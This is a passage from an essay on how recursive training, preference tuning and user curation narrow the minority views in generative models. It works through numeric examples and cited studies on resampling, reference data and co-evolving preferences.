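Resampling needs even more information about groups, because someone must label the examples by group and decide what share each group should have. In *Fairness Feedback Loops* (2024), Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot proposed a form of resampling they call algorithmic reparation and tested it in recursive training. It favours groups that would otherwise become underrepresented in the training data, so that each new model learns from a more representative set.

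In the earlier table on sharpening, a view that starts at 1% falls to 0.32% after one round at a temperature of 0.8, so 10,000 generated texts include about 32 that express it. If the developer resamples by using each of those texts about three times, the view returns to 1%, and doing this every round keeps the share from falling. But resampling preserves a group's share better than it preserves disagreement within the group. The next model learns from 32 different texts instead of 100, so an unusual argument for the view may already be missing.

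Labelling errors can also undo the correction. If a program finds all 32 texts but also wrongly labels 5% of the other texts as expressing the view, it labels about 530 texts in total, and only 6% of those are correct. Resampling would then mostly duplicate texts that don't express the view. For rare views, a developer would need people who know the view to check the labels.

*Statistical Equity* (2020) applied a related idea to programs that classify people. Its training objective compensates for past bias in the data, and the paper tested it over repeated rounds of training on criminal-justice and income records. Those records identify the groups in advance, but an essay rarely comes with a label for its author's group, and two members of the same group may disagree about a custom the essay describes.

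*The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* (2018) points out that correcting biased data requires knowing how the bias arose or judging what unbiased data would look like. In its example, police use arrest records to decide where to patrol, and the patrols produce more arrests in the same places. Other researchers found that adding crimes reported by residents weakened this feedback loop. A survey of a community's members could do the same for moral views, because it gives each view a target share that doesn't come from model output.

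Someone still has to decide whom to survey. If a village association defines the group, the view of a woman who rejects the village's inheritance rule may be lost in an average with those of people who accept it. If the developer uses official census categories, people who have left a religion may not appear. It would be better to let several organisations, including critics within a community, propose groups, and to publish the list with the target shares so that people can object. The developer would still have the final say unless a contract or law gave that power to someone else.

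### How much a clean corpus matters after tuning

Tuning can cut a minority view's share of answers from 10% to 1.5%, which may make protecting the pre-training corpus seem pointless. Lanchantin and colleagues describe the variety learned in pre-training as collapsing during preference tuning, and the formula also suggests that tuning has more influence than pre-training on a model's usual answers. The starting probability is counted once in the formula, while the raters' preference is counted ten times at β = 0.1. If 55% of raters prefer the majority's answer, reducing that to 50% has the same effect as raising the minority view's share in the starting model from 10% to 45%.

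But the starting share still multiplies the result. The next table covers a view found in 10% of human texts, using a reward gap of 1 and starting shares from the accumulation calculations.

| Training text on the subject | Share before tuning | β = 1 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All human | 10% | 3.9% | 1.5% |
| About a quarter from models | 8.8% | 3.4% | 1.3% |
| Nine tenths from models | 1.5% | 0.6% | 0.2% |

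For a subject with plenty of human text, removing contamination raises the minority view's final share only slightly, while a gentler training objective raises it far more. For a small community whose subject AI text has flooded, restoring the human text raises the final share about sevenfold. Neither measure is enough alone, and even with a completely clean corpus, the view in this example gets less than half its original share after tuning.

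No training objective can restore a view that is missing from the corpus. Every formula here multiplies by the starting probability, raised to some power, so a text that starts at zero stays at zero. A real language model gives every possible text some tiny probability, but nobody will find an undocumented inheritance rule by sampling random stories about inheritance. A high α makes all improbable texts more likely, including invented customs, and raters from outside the community couldn't tell which customs were real. The rule first has to be added to the corpus through a text or an interview.

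The corpus also matters when users ask directly about a minority. The formula applies to each question separately. Raters may prefer the majority's rule when a user asks how families should divide property, but an accurate description when a user asks about the custom in a particular village. A model can give that description only if it has learned about the custom. Tuning probably has more influence on the view a model expresses by default, while the corpus has more influence on what it can explain when asked.

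Reward models also depend on a corpus. Slocum and colleagues built one of theirs from a pre-trained Mistral model, as developers commonly do, so what that model had learned about the world could affect the reward model's scores. In the biography experiment, Proskurina and colleagues used continued pre-training without preference tuning, and the gap between men and women still widened, so post-training can't be the only cause of such losses.

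To compare the two defences directly, researchers would need to train two models on corpora that differ only in how often they express a known set of minority views, then tune each in two ways to produce four models. They could then count those views in the models' answers to both general and specific questions. Using small models would keep the cost low, and the results would show which defence should get more of a limited budget.

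### When users' choices become training data

People's choices can cause the same narrowing even when no developer tunes a model. The image generator Midjourney shows four pictures for each request, and users pick one to enlarge. JourneyDB, a public data set, contains the pictures they picked. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when each new model trains on pictures chosen this way.

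If users choose from a very large number of outputs, each round multiplies an answer's probability by exp(reward). After t rounds without other data, the result is the same as preference tuning with β = 1/t. In the earlier example, a view that starts at 10% and has a reward 1 lower falls to 3.9% after one round, 1.5% after two, and about one answer in 200,000 after ten. The decline is slower with fewer options. After one round, the view falls to 4.7% if users choose from four answers and 5.8% if they choose from two.

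Ferbach and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, whose pictures fall into ten classes. When they selected pictures that a classifier identified as aeroplanes, the generator ended up producing almost nothing else. In a second experiment, they selected the pictures with the highest classifier confidence, regardless of class. The classes still became increasingly unequal, because the classifier had higher confidence for some than for others. Selecting essays only for clear writing could disadvantage a community in the same way, if the judges find its members' style less clear.

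Mixing in real pictures prevented this. When two thirds of the data in each round was real, the classes stayed roughly equal and the average score still rose before levelling off. The 10% view would keep a share of about 6.2% if half the text were human-written, and 1.5% if a tenth were, assuming users choose from a large number of answers. Human text therefore protects against selection by users about as well as against a temperature of 0.8.

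Ferbach and colleagues also point out that the people selecting the images are not typical of humanity. According to the documentation for another image collection, most of its raters came from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies, and the researchers suspect the same of JourneyDB. A reward that seems neutral to such a group may not seem neutral to others.

Their theory assumes that people's preferences stay fixed. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) drop that assumption in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*. In their model, users select outputs that fit their preferences, the next model learns from those outputs, and users' preferences then move part of the way towards what the new model produces. If the model trains only on selected outputs, any option with a large enough head start can take over completely, and users come to prefer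 it. A small early advantage can therefore decide which option wins.

Tuning costs much less than pre-training, so a developer could collect new ratings every year and update a model to reflect people's current values. But if the model has influenced those ratings, the update will partly reproduce the model's earlier answers.

Wei and colleagues prove that a large enough share of outside reference data leads to the same stable result from any starting point. They also show how to choose the reference data and its share so that the final mixture keeps a specified amount of variety at the lowest cost. They report that experiments with images and with GPT-2 trained on news agreed with their theory.

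The guarantee requires a lot of reference data. With preferences about as strong as in the 10% example, the bounds can ensure a single result only if less than 0.7% of the training data is synthetic. Even if users chose almost at random, the limit would be about 17%. These are worst-case bounds, and real systems may remain stable with far more synthetic data, as the mixed picture experiment suggests.

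The reference data in this theory are also fixed, so they go out of date as an archive does. A developer would have to renew them, ideally with interviews that include people who seldom use chatbots. Even those people may have picked up some of a chatbot's opinions from friends who use one.
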